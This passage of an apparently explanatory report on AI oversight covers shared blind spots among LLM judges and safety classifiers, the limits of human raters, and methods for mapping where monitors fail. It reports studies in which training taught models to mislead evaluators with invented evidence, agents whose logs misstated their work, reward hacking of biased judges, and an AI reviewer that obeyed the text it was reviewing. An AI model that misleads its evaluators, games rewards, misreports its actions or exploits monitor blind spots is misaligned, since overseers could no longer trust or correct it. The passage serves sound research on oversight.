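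Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Some of the "errors" may therefore be reasonable interpretations, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

The most capable models may be the worst choice as second opinions on each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. On a general test, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were about as informative as 1.4 independent judges. On a safety test, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. If two judges each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of cases, compared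 with 0.64% if their errors were independent. Each therefore repeats roughly 60% of the other's errors.

Weaker open-weight models made more independent errors. On the general test, their errors had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of the frontier models. Adding five of the weaker models to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, while adding a second copy of a judge that differed only in its random training seed raised it by just 0.11.

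A high effective number of judges doesn't by itself make a pair useful for finding misses. The weak judges were wrong about a third of the time. On these figures, a weak judge would still repeat about 45% of a frontier judge's errors, and the two would disagree on about 35% of all cases, compared with about 6% for two frontier judges. By pairing a frontier judge with a weak judge instead of a second frontier judge, the lab would find somewhat more of the frontier judge's errors but would have to review more than five times as many conflicts.

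### Different designs and different evidence

Different kinds of models can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with language models that can reason before answering. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The judges rated essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The human raters may have followed habits that the judges were never told about, which would make the judges look wrong together. If the lab cares what those raters think, that is also a shared blind spot.

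Giving an overseer different evidence may help more than adding overseers who see the same evidence. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) examines failures that no single record can reveal, such as one customer's data leaking into another customer's results. Detecting such a leak requires running the system again with the first customer's data changed and checking whether the second customer's results change. When Xu told language-model monitors to imagine the second run, they were right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. When they received a real second run and applied the same rule, they were right 90% of the time. Adding more monitors that read only the first record would not have closed that gap.

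In an unplanned demonstration, two frontier judges certified an earlier version of Xu's benchmark as sound, but a simple statistical test found a bias that invalidated three of the study's findings.

The replay of Anthropic's July incidents fits this pattern, since what the offline monitor caught depended on whether it could read the model's written reasoning. Some overseers, such as activation probes, use different evidence. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while it works. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors at recognising conversations in which errors could do significant harm, and they used far less compute. But developers have to choose in advance which concepts to train probes on, and anything they overlook can become a blind spot. A lab would still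 need to measure how often its text monitors miss the cases that a probe misses.

### One safety judge's confident misses

The most direct evidence on shared blind spots in safety classifiers comes from a November 2026 study by Lee and colleagues. They gave Jev 1,609 responses that people had labelled, 267 of them harmful. They let Jev decide alone when its confidence was at least 93% and treated the other 19.4% of responses as cases for a stronger judge. Jev confidently judged 30 of the 267 harmful responses safe, but never confidently judged a harmless response harmful.

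They then tested two guard classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, on the same responses. Each classifier also passed on the 19.4% of responses it was least sure about, so the three were comparable. If its misses were independent of Jev's, Llama-Guard-3 should have shared about 30 × 29/267 = 3.3 of them:

| Classifier | Its own confident misses | Jev's misses it should share if independent | Jev's misses it did share |
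|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | 29 | 3.3 | 15 of 30 |
| WildGuard | 33 | 3.7 | 16 of 30 |

The actual overlap is more than four times what independence predicts. This comparison holds only if the 15 and 16 are confident misses, like the 29 and 33. Lee and colleagues don't say so, but their estimate that Llama-Guard-3 should share "about 3" implies it. If the 15 and 16 include misses the classifiers were unsure about, the expected overlap would be higher. The classifiers' reported F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flags that are correct, limit how many harmful responses they can have missed in total, so the expected overlap could be at most 14 for Llama-Guard-3 and 12 for WildGuard. The observed overlap would still be higher, but not by much.

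A second classifier would still have been worthwhile. On the more likely reading, Llama-Guard-3 flagged or gave an uncertain verdict on the other 15 of Jev's 30 misses, so using both would have halved the number of harmful responses that nobody looked at. If the two classifiers' errors had been independent, the number would have fallen by almost 90%. An updated version of Jev was much less useful as a second classifier. It made 29 confident misses on the same test, and its verdicts matched the old version's at least 98% of the time on each test set.

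Stronger judges did poorly in a smaller test. During a separate training experiment, people identified 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, while GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the rest. GPT-4o-mini did catch 7 of the 9 harmful responses that Jev was uncertain about. So sending a stronger model Jev's confident cases, as well as its uncertain ones, may not help much. But ten cases are very few, and whether they were harmful is debatable. The two people labelling the responses often disagreed (see the next section), and they didn't both call any of the ten harmful.

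### Estimating the cases that nobody caught

A lab can also use two overseers' catches to estimate how many bad cases both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

In the invented example at the start of this section, A found 60 bad cases and B found 50, with 30 in common. B therefore caught 30 of A's 60, or half. If B catches half of all bad cases and it caught 50, there must be about 100 in all. Between them the monitors found 80, so about 20 remain unseen. In general:

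**estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both**

A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate to 99. Chance alone gives it a 95% interval of roughly 84 to 115.

The calculation assumes that B is as good at catching the cases A missed as the ones A caught. Shared blind spots violate this assumption. Suppose there are another 100 bad cases in a programming language that neither monitor understands. The monitors still find 60 and 50, with 30 in common, so the estimate is still 100. But the true total is now 200, and 120 cases remain unseen instead of 20. The estimate is also too low if the cases that are hard for A merely tend to be hard for B, because the monitors then share more catches than independent monitors with the same recall would.

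The figures in Lee and colleagues show how wrong this estimate can be, because people had labelled all the harmful responses. If we count a response as caught when a classifier flagged it or was unsure about it, Jev caught 237 of the 267 harmful responses, Llama-Guard-3 caught 238, and both caught 223. At least one of them caught 252. The formula estimates a total of 253, which implies that one harmful response escaped both, but 15 actually did. With WildGuard in place of Llama-Guard-3, the estimate is again one and the true number is 16.

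The formula can also overestimate the total. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which traces the method's use in software inspection, gives a simple case. If one list is complete and half the items on the other are false alarms, the estimate is double the true total. A lab therefore has to remove false alarms before counting. Monitors that specialise in different kinds of harm also inflate the estimate, because they catch few of the same problems even if together they miss very little.

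*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) extends capture-recapture to AI agents' actions that are missing from logs, using synthetic data. The same caution applies, because if one setting turns off two logs together, the estimate of unrecorded actions will be zero. When the lists contain only confirmed cases and the overseers don't specialise, a capture-recapture estimate is best read as a rough minimum.

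### What agreement can certify

A second "fine" verdict is less reassuring the more misses the overseers share. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is bad and each monitor catches 90% of the bad ones. About one in 10,000 of the transcripts that the first monitor passes will be bad. If a second monitor with independent errors also passes them, the rate falls to about one in 100,000. If the second monitor shares half of the first one's misses, as Llama-Guard-3 did with Jev, the rate falls only to about one in 20,000, and if it shares all of them, the rate doesn't fall.

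A lab can measure how much two overseers' blind spots overlap by giving both the same planted bad cases and counting how many both miss. If each misses 20 of 200 cases and their misses are independent, the lab should expect both to miss about two of the same cases, so 12 would be a clear warning that they share a blind spot. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes that judges share.

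To find the kinds of bad case that nobody thought to plant, someone has to read a random sample of the transcripts that both monitors passed. In the invented example, there were 99,720 of these. If reviewers read 3,000 and found nothing wrong, then by the rule of three there could still be up to about 100 bad cases among the 99,720, five times the capture-recapture estimate. The monitors agreed on 99.76% of transcripts, but that percentage would be the same whether both had missed 20 bad cases or 100.

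## Where do human raters and reviewers fall short?

Most of the methods so far treat a person's verdict as the truth. People decide whether a flagged transcript is really bad and which of two conflicting overseers was right. If they are consistently wrong about some kind of case, every score based on their verdicts will be wrong about it too.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish what developers want, such as a correct answer, from what raters approve and from the score a reward model predicts. The reward model learns only from the raters' approval, so it inherits their weaknesses.

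Training can also magnify a modest error. Suppose raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 60% of the time. By the formula given earlier, a reward model that fits these choices exactly gives the wrong answer a reward 0.41 higher. If nothing else constrains the main model, training on that reward will make it give the confident wrong answer almost every time.

### Why people misjudge cases

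Some raters don't know enough about the subject. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public questions from nine datasets and took the majority answer. The majority was right on 44% of graduate-level science questions, against 68% for the model GPT-5-mini. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions, it was right on 12.5%, against 19% for the model. People beat the model only on a dataset about spotting deception, by one question out of 60.

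Skill also matters among people who know the subject. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python checked code from an AI agent. Some of the code had a defect that the provided tests did not detect. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact figures are uncertain because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

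Other raters know enough but have too little time. In one of Wen and colleagues' tasks, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens, which most people would need far longer to read. Even before the training described below, the evaluators were wrong 41% to 43% of the time on two-option questions, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The answer key came from people who had answered the same questions without a time limit.

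A rater with enough knowledge and time may still misread a case from an unfamiliar language or culture. A threat that depends on local slang can look harmless in translation, and a blunt but ordinary request can look hostile. Wen and colleagues hired only native English speakers for the reading task, so their error rates don't reflect this problem. A lab could measure it by giving the same Swahili conversations to native speakers and to people who read a translation, and examining the cases where the two groups disagree.

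Long runs of harmless cases also make people miss more of the bad ones. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers during normal work than in that session. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

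People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers attribute this mainly to a change in what people count as suspicious, so even a well-rested reviewer can have the problem. If the effect also occurs with transcripts, a lab that tests reviewers on a set in which half the cases are bad will overestimate the share of bad cases they will recognise in a real queue, where few cases are bad.

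People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Similarly, participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

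A lopsided queue can also cause the opposite error. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify galaxy images that an AI model had handed over as too hard. When most images belonged to one class, people became less accurate on that class, apparently because they doubted that so many answers in a row could be the same. A reviewer whose queue is nearly all false alarms might therefore start to escalate harmless cases. A person who has to approve each step an AI agent takes may stop reading the requests, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue".

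### Training on human approval

Persuasive presentation is a particular problem because training can strengthen it. Wen and colleagues tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and they trained it against reward models. The other wrote programs, and they trained it against a simple stand-in for human judgement. A program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot had typically checked a program with two or three easy tests.

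People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The table gives the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
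| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The evaluators spent at least as long on the later answers, so they had not become lazier. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

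The reading results have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage and the main model saw only a short piece of it. A 2026 version of the critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), estimates that the piece was too short to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. In those cases, the model could learn only to sound right. When the critics used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full passage, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

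Wen and colleagues replied that such truncation is common, and that withholding the passage simulates a rater who has no time to read it. The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They would also be somewhat surprised if similar faults explained most of the programming result. So the reading experiments are good evidence of what can happen when a reward model cannot check facts, but weak evidence about ordinary training. The programming result is more persuasive, although its setup also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

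### Reading the agent's own account

People who review an agent's work often start with the agent's explanation of it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that a reviewer "tends to nod along" with the agent's stated intent. The article's source, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. The researchers derived this pattern, which they call "rationale-anchored review", by modelling a generic AI company from public documents. They did not observe any reviewers, and they point out that only developers have the data to show how severe the effect is.

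The mechanism is plausible, however. The reviewer gets the explanation with the code, and so checks whether the code fits the explanation instead of working out what the code does. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. They also describe a slower version, in which the tests and documentation that agents write build up until they become the standard for judging later work.

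*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, in which participants reviewed the work of an agent that browses the web. In one food order, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the old interface.

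In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants knew that the provided tests covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Feedback may help, since the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw the results of their first three tasks, although their confidence hardly changed.

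Agents' accounts are hard to check partly because they are usually right. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a codebase written entirely by AI and found that Claude's statements were 94.3% accurate when it reported or verified a fact, but 79.4% accurate when it proposed a design fix. About one response in four or five contained an inaccuracy. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes showing reviewers the agent's claims separately from the recorded output of its tools, and showing whether a test belonged to the project or was a script the agent had written. This proposal would have exposed the discrepancy in the food order only if the record had included the cart itself.

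### Does AI help people judge strong models?

AI assistance often makes people more accurate, but not more accurate than the AI alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 non-experts questions about law, medicine and an artificial language, then let them question a language model. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks.

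| Study | People alone | AI alone | People and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The last column covers two different arrangements. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants made the final decision themselves. In the other two studies, a rule kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people. The rule worked for Jain and colleagues because people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, scoring 71.3% to the AI's 60.5%. In Xu and colleagues' study, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did not identify those questions well.

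The kind of help also matters. When Jain and colleagues showed people the AI's verdict with its reasoning, they were less accurate on sentences the AI had got wrong than they were without help. Search results and quoted evidence alone raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't lower it where the AI was wrong. This benefit disappeared as the raters gained practice, and by then showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall. A lab therefore has to repeat such tests as its raters change, and also as models change, since all three studies used models well behind today's best.

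### Measuring the raters

A lab can test raters with questions whose answers it already knows. It needs enough questions in each subject, because a rater who gets 30 out of 40 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 86%. The lab can also have specialists re-rate a random sample of the raters' ordinary work, as in the audits described earlier.

To find out why raters fail, the lab can give them all the same cases and randomly choose who works under the usual time limit and who has no limit. If the raters without a limit do much better, time is the problem. If both groups do badly and specialists do well, the raters lack expertise.

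All these methods need a trusted answer. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without one, using several people's labels for the same cases:

1. Take the majority label for each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses to estimate how often the rater passes bad cases and flags harmless ones.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each case is bad, giving more weight to accurate raters.
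4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

A simplified example shows why agreement contains this information. Suppose each rater is equally accurate on bad and harmless cases, and the raters' errors are independent. Two raters with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives:

**2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)**

Suppose raters A and B agree on 82% of cases, and each agrees with C on 58%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.64 for A and B, and 0.16 for each pair that includes C. If a is A's accuracy, multiplying the values for the two pairs that include A and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 0.64. A's accuracy is therefore 90% if A does better than chance. The same calculation gives 90% for B and 60% for C.

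Shared mistakes inflate the estimate. Suppose another kind of case makes up a tenth of the total, and all three raters always get it wrong. They now agree more often, so the calculation puts A's accuracy at 91% when it is really 81%. The method can identify a careless rater, but not a blind spot that all the raters share.

### When raters disagree about values

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that each case has one correct answer. This is true of factual questions, such as whether a set of instructions would produce a poison, but it may not be true of whether a joke about religion is acceptable. If 70 of 100 raters accept such jokes and the same 30 always object, the method will rate the 30 as inaccurate. A reward model trained on the pooled labels will favour the majority's taste, with no record that the other raters disagreed.

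The lab can separate the two kinds of disagreement by giving raters more time, better evidence or a specialist's explanation. Disagreement that comes from error should then shrink, while disagreement over values should mostly remain, with each rater giving the same answer again a month later. A clear written rule can turn part of a values question into a factual one, because people who disagree about a joke may still agree on whether it breaks the rule. Whoever is responsible for the rule then has to settle the remaining disagreement, and the lab should keep a record of how the raters split.

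Real cases often mix the two. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study noticed an error in the agent's work but decided it was acceptable. Others changed their idea of a correct result partway through a task. The two people who labelled Jev's confident misses may have disagreed about what the responses contained or about how much harm is too much. A lab that asks raters to give a reason with each verdict has some chance of telling which kind of disagreement it is.

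### Tasks nobody available can judge

A lab may have no one who can reliably judge some work, such as a long argument in a new field, even with unlimited time. The lab then can't measure its raters against specialists, and the raters may agree only because the same argument convinced them all.

One proposed remedy is to split the task into parts that people can check. Xu and colleagues tried this on the questions their model was least sure about. It improved people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 on fact-finding, though each figure comes from at most about 30 questions. It did not improve accuracy on any of the three deception datasets. The researchers suspect that the parts covered a conversation's topic instead of whether the AI was being deceptive. Every part of a misleading answer can be true, so this weakness is likely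 to matter most for the failures that labs consider most serious.

Another remedy is to have AI models criticise the work. Recchia and colleagues found that people who first read arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, although their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. In Jain and colleagues' study, a similar debate neither helped nor hurt. AI critics can also miss what matters to people. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three AI agents reviewed files of instructions for coding agents and raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the valid concerns that human reviewers had raised. In several cases, the reviewing agent followed the instructions it was supposed to assess. A critic may also share the errors of the model it criticises, as the previous section described.

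The lab can also test its raters on problems whose answers will become known later. For example, raters could judge an AI model's predictions about 100 experiments before anyone runs them, and the lab could compare their verdicts with the results. This is the soundest of the three remedies, because a persuasive argument can't change an experiment's result. It is slow, though, and by the time the results arrive, the lab may have a new model and different raters. It also measures judgement only on questions that eventually get an answer. A hidden flaw in a model's reasoning may never produce a checkable result, and success at judging predictions is limited evidence that the raters would notice such a flaw.

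## How can scattered misses be turned into a map of weak regions?

Seeded tests, audits and conflicts between overseers all leave a lab with a list of individual misses. The lab can correct every case on the list and still miss the next one like it. To prevent that, it has to work out what the misses have in common, put that into words, and check that the words describe a real weakness. Researchers call this slice discovery or blind spot discovery. The usual procedure has four steps:

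1. Represent each case as a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. These can come from the overseer's internal representation or from a separate embedding model, which gives similar vectors to cases with similar content.
2. Group similar cases into clusters and find the clusters with unusually many misses.
3. Have a person or a language model read examples from each of those clusters and describe what they share.
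4. Collect fresh cases that fit the description and measure how often the overseer misses them.

A lab that stops after the third step may have a convincing description of a weakness that doesn't exist.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has 2,000 conversations that people have confirmed as harmful, and its classifier missed 200 of them, or 10%. The lab groups the conversations by content into 50 clusters of 40, so the average cluster contains four misses. One cluster, mostly chemistry questions in Swahili, contains 14 misses. Another, mostly long role-play, contains nine.

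Nine misses in a cluster of 40 is weak evidence of a weakness, because the lab searched 50 clusters. If the classifier missed 10% of every kind of case, any one cluster would have nine or more misses only 1.55% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 50 would is 1 − 0.9845⁵⁰, or about 54%. A simple correction is to divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of clusters searched, which gives 0.1%. A cluster of 40 then needs at least 12 misses to count as evidence of a weakness. The Swahili cluster has enough misses, but the role-play cluster does not.

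This arithmetic is valid only if the lab formed the clusters without looking at which cases were misses. Many tools group cases by error as well as by similarity. This helps them find small weak regions, but it also produces clusters full of misses where no special weakness exists. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of images of zebras with people. A tool that returned only the other 10% would make the classifier appear to fail on all such images.

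Fresh cases avoid both problems. Suppose the lab writes or collects 100 new harmful conversations for each description, plus some that match only half of the Swahili one:

| Fresh harmful cases | Tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions in Swahili | 100 | 28 |
| Other questions in Swahili | 100 | 11 |
| Chemistry questions in English | 100 | 10 |
| Long role-play | 100 | 12 |

The role-play cluster was probably chance. The weakness on chemistry in Swahili is real, with a 95% interval for the miss rate of about 20% to 37%. The new estimate of 28% is lower than the original cluster's 35%, as expected, because the lab picked that cluster for its high count, and luck probably contributed to that count. The two middle rows show that the classifier performs about as well as usual on Swahili and on chemistry separately. If the lab had labelled the cluster "Swahili" and collected general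 Swahili training data, it might have fixed very little.

### Finding enough confident misses

Clustering needs many misses, and confident misses are hard to find. The 2011 paper *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, describes classifiers that kept advertisements off objectionable web pages. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contained hate speech. If a classifier correctly labeled 95% of the pages with hate speech and 95% of those without, someone would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one with hate speech that it had missed.

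So they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look for the classifier's mistakes. Their early designs failed. People mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final design split the two types of error into separate tasks and paid more for mistakes the classifier was more confident about, up to 50 cents for a page it misjudged with full confidence.

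In the hate speech task, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages the researchers sampled evenly across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. These percentages measure how efficient the search was, not what share of all the classifiers' errors people found. The classifiers had been completely confident in a quarter of the errors people found.

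Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the submitted errors were isolated. They trained a new model on some of them, and it classified the rest fairly well, which suggests that the errors followed patterns. The same model did badly on the errors from ordinary sampling, so paying people to search had revealed different weaknesses from those that sampling found.

A lab can instead let an algorithm decide which cases people should label. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, used "unknown unknowns" to mean errors that a model makes with high confidence, which include the confident misses discussed here. Their method groups confident verdicts by content and confidence, then spends a fixed number of labels across the groups. In simplified form, it always takes the next case from the group with the highest priority:

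**priority = share of labelled cases that were errors + √(2 × ln(all labels so far) / labels in this group)**

Suppose the lab has used 100 labels. One group has 10 errors among 40 labelled cases, so its priority is 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73. Another has no errors among five, so its priority is 0 + 1.36 = 1.36. The method chooses the second group next, because five labels are too few to dismiss it. If the lab labels more cases there without finding an error, that group's priority falls and the method returns to the first group.

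In one test, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a classifier only on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it confidently mistook white dogs for cats. The method used many of its labels on groups of white and brown dogs and few on white cats, which the classifier mostly got right. With enough labels for a fifth of the confident predictions, the method did better than choosing cases at random, the least confident cases, or those least like the training data. The researchers scored it by how far it fell short of an ideal search, which doesn't show what share of the confident errors it found. They state that the method works only if errors cluster and the available features can distinguish the clusters; otherwise it would do no better than a blind search.

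### How often tools recover known weaknesses

Later tools automate the search for regions. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that searches a model's internal representation for the area with the highest average error. The area has to contain a minimum share of the data, such as 5%, because otherwise the method would return only the single worst case. On a model that rated Amazon reviews as positive or negative, it found a group of reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently rated negative because it had trained only on English. When the researchers just listed the reviews with the largest errors, most were mistakes in the data, with star ratings that contradicted the text.

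Measuring how much a tool overlooks requires weaknesses that researchers already know about. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 tests with known weak regions from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Their tool, also called Domino, found the weak region in 36% of the tests, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. Domino uses an embedding model trained on both images and text, so it can also pick the phrase that best matches a cluster. On photographs, its first choice was the correct name for 35% to 41% of regions, depending on the cause of the weakness. The researchers warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security.

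Plumb and colleagues planted the weaknesses themselves. They trained image classifiers with wrong labels for one to three kinds of image, confirmed that the classifiers had learned to fail on these, and ran four tools, including their own, PlaneSpot:

| Tool | Planted blind spots found, synthetic shapes | Reported blind spots that were false, synthetic shapes | Planted blind spots found, photographs |
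|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The tools' performance fell more on photographs than the scores show, because the researchers used a more lenient definition of success there. They couldn't calculate false reports for photographs, since a classifier trained on real images may have blind spots that nobody planted. The tools also did worse when a classifier had more blind spots, often because they merged several into one, and most did worse when a blind spot was more specific. Both findings matter for safety classifiers, which probably have many specific blind spots.

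People can also misread what the tools find. According to *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), users disagree about what the images in a cluster have in common. Even when a description fits most of a cluster, the model may do well on many other images that match that description.

All these tests used older models, and mostly images, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a lab's monitors. But the tests do suggest that failing to find a weak region is poor evidence that none exists.

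### Letting a language model propose the weakness

Recent methods have a language model write the descriptions. If it is given only the misses, it may describe something equally true of the cases the overseer got right. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which looks for failures of language models, therefore pairs failures at the edge of each cluster with the most similar cases that the tested model handled correctly. A second language model then uses both to describe the weakness. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tests several versions of this step on known weaknesses, including one that gives GPT-4o only the failures and another that has it contrast them with successes.

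A lab can test a suspected weakness in a reward model by editing answers. For example, to check whether the model favours extra blank lines, the lab adds some to 200 answers, changes nothing else, and calculates the average change in reward. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model repeatedly propose and refine hypotheses about what a reward model favours. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model with public weights, often favoured answers with redundant spacing and answers with made-up content.

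*RewardExplainer* (2026) started from only 50 pairs of answers scored by another reward model. After filtering out explanations that failed a test of this kind, it found six candidate weaknesses, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Further training on examples built around such weaknesses made reward models more robust to them. Fifty pairs are enough to find some common preferences, but they could easily include no example of a rare one. Someone also has to decide which preferences are faults, since people may well want an answer to state its uncertainty in numbers.

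*BiasScope* (2026) looks for biases in language models that act as judges. It alters test cases to provoke mistakes, has the judge explain its verdicts, and uses a second model to extract possible biases from the explanations. It then tests whether each possible bias affects the verdicts. This step is essential because a judge's explanations can be wrong, as Llama's were in Kezendirane's test.

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to describe a whole reward model at once by converting it into a readable rubric. A reviewer could then check the rubric for criteria that nobody intended, but would miss any that it leaves out.

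Planted weaknesses are useful here too. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a language-model judge one known bias at a time by adding a bonus to its score:

**biased score = ordinary score + 0.5 if the answer has the chosen feature**

The features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers then trained a small model against the judge on two sets of tasks, which made eight combinations of feature and task set. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of them, starting between step 68 and step 478. It never did so in the other two during the experiment, so a lab that looked for a judge's weaknesses only by watching what models learn to exploit would have missed those two.

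*BELLS-O* (2026) uses a simpler method for safety classifiers that involves no clustering. It sorts harmful prompts into named categories and counts a category as a blind spot if a classifier's detection rate there is at least 20 percentage points below its overall rate. OpenAI's omni-moderation classifier detected 32% of harmful outputs in the category "harmful manipulation", compared with 69.9% overall. Nvidia's Nemotron guard was also weak in this category, at 64.3% compared with 87.3% overall. Each category has only about 100 prompts, so its rate is uncertain by about nine points either way. OpenAI's gap is far too large to be noise, but Nvidia's true gap could be below the 20-point threshold. Even a classifier that detected only 30% of harmful prompts in every category would have no blind spots under this definition.

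### Clustering live traffic

A lab can also cluster its traffic before it knows of any misses and look for groups that deserve attention. The security company Sangfor does this by comparing traffic with its classifier's training data. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how it embeds each conversation and calculates a novelty score:

**novelty = average of (1 − similarity) to the 10 most similar training examples**

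The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training data, clusters them, and sends staff any cluster of at least 30 conversations. Staff decide whether each cluster represents a new kind of harm, a harmless change in use, or noise. The minimum size is necessary because about 10,000 of every million new conversations would exceed the threshold even if they were just like the training data.

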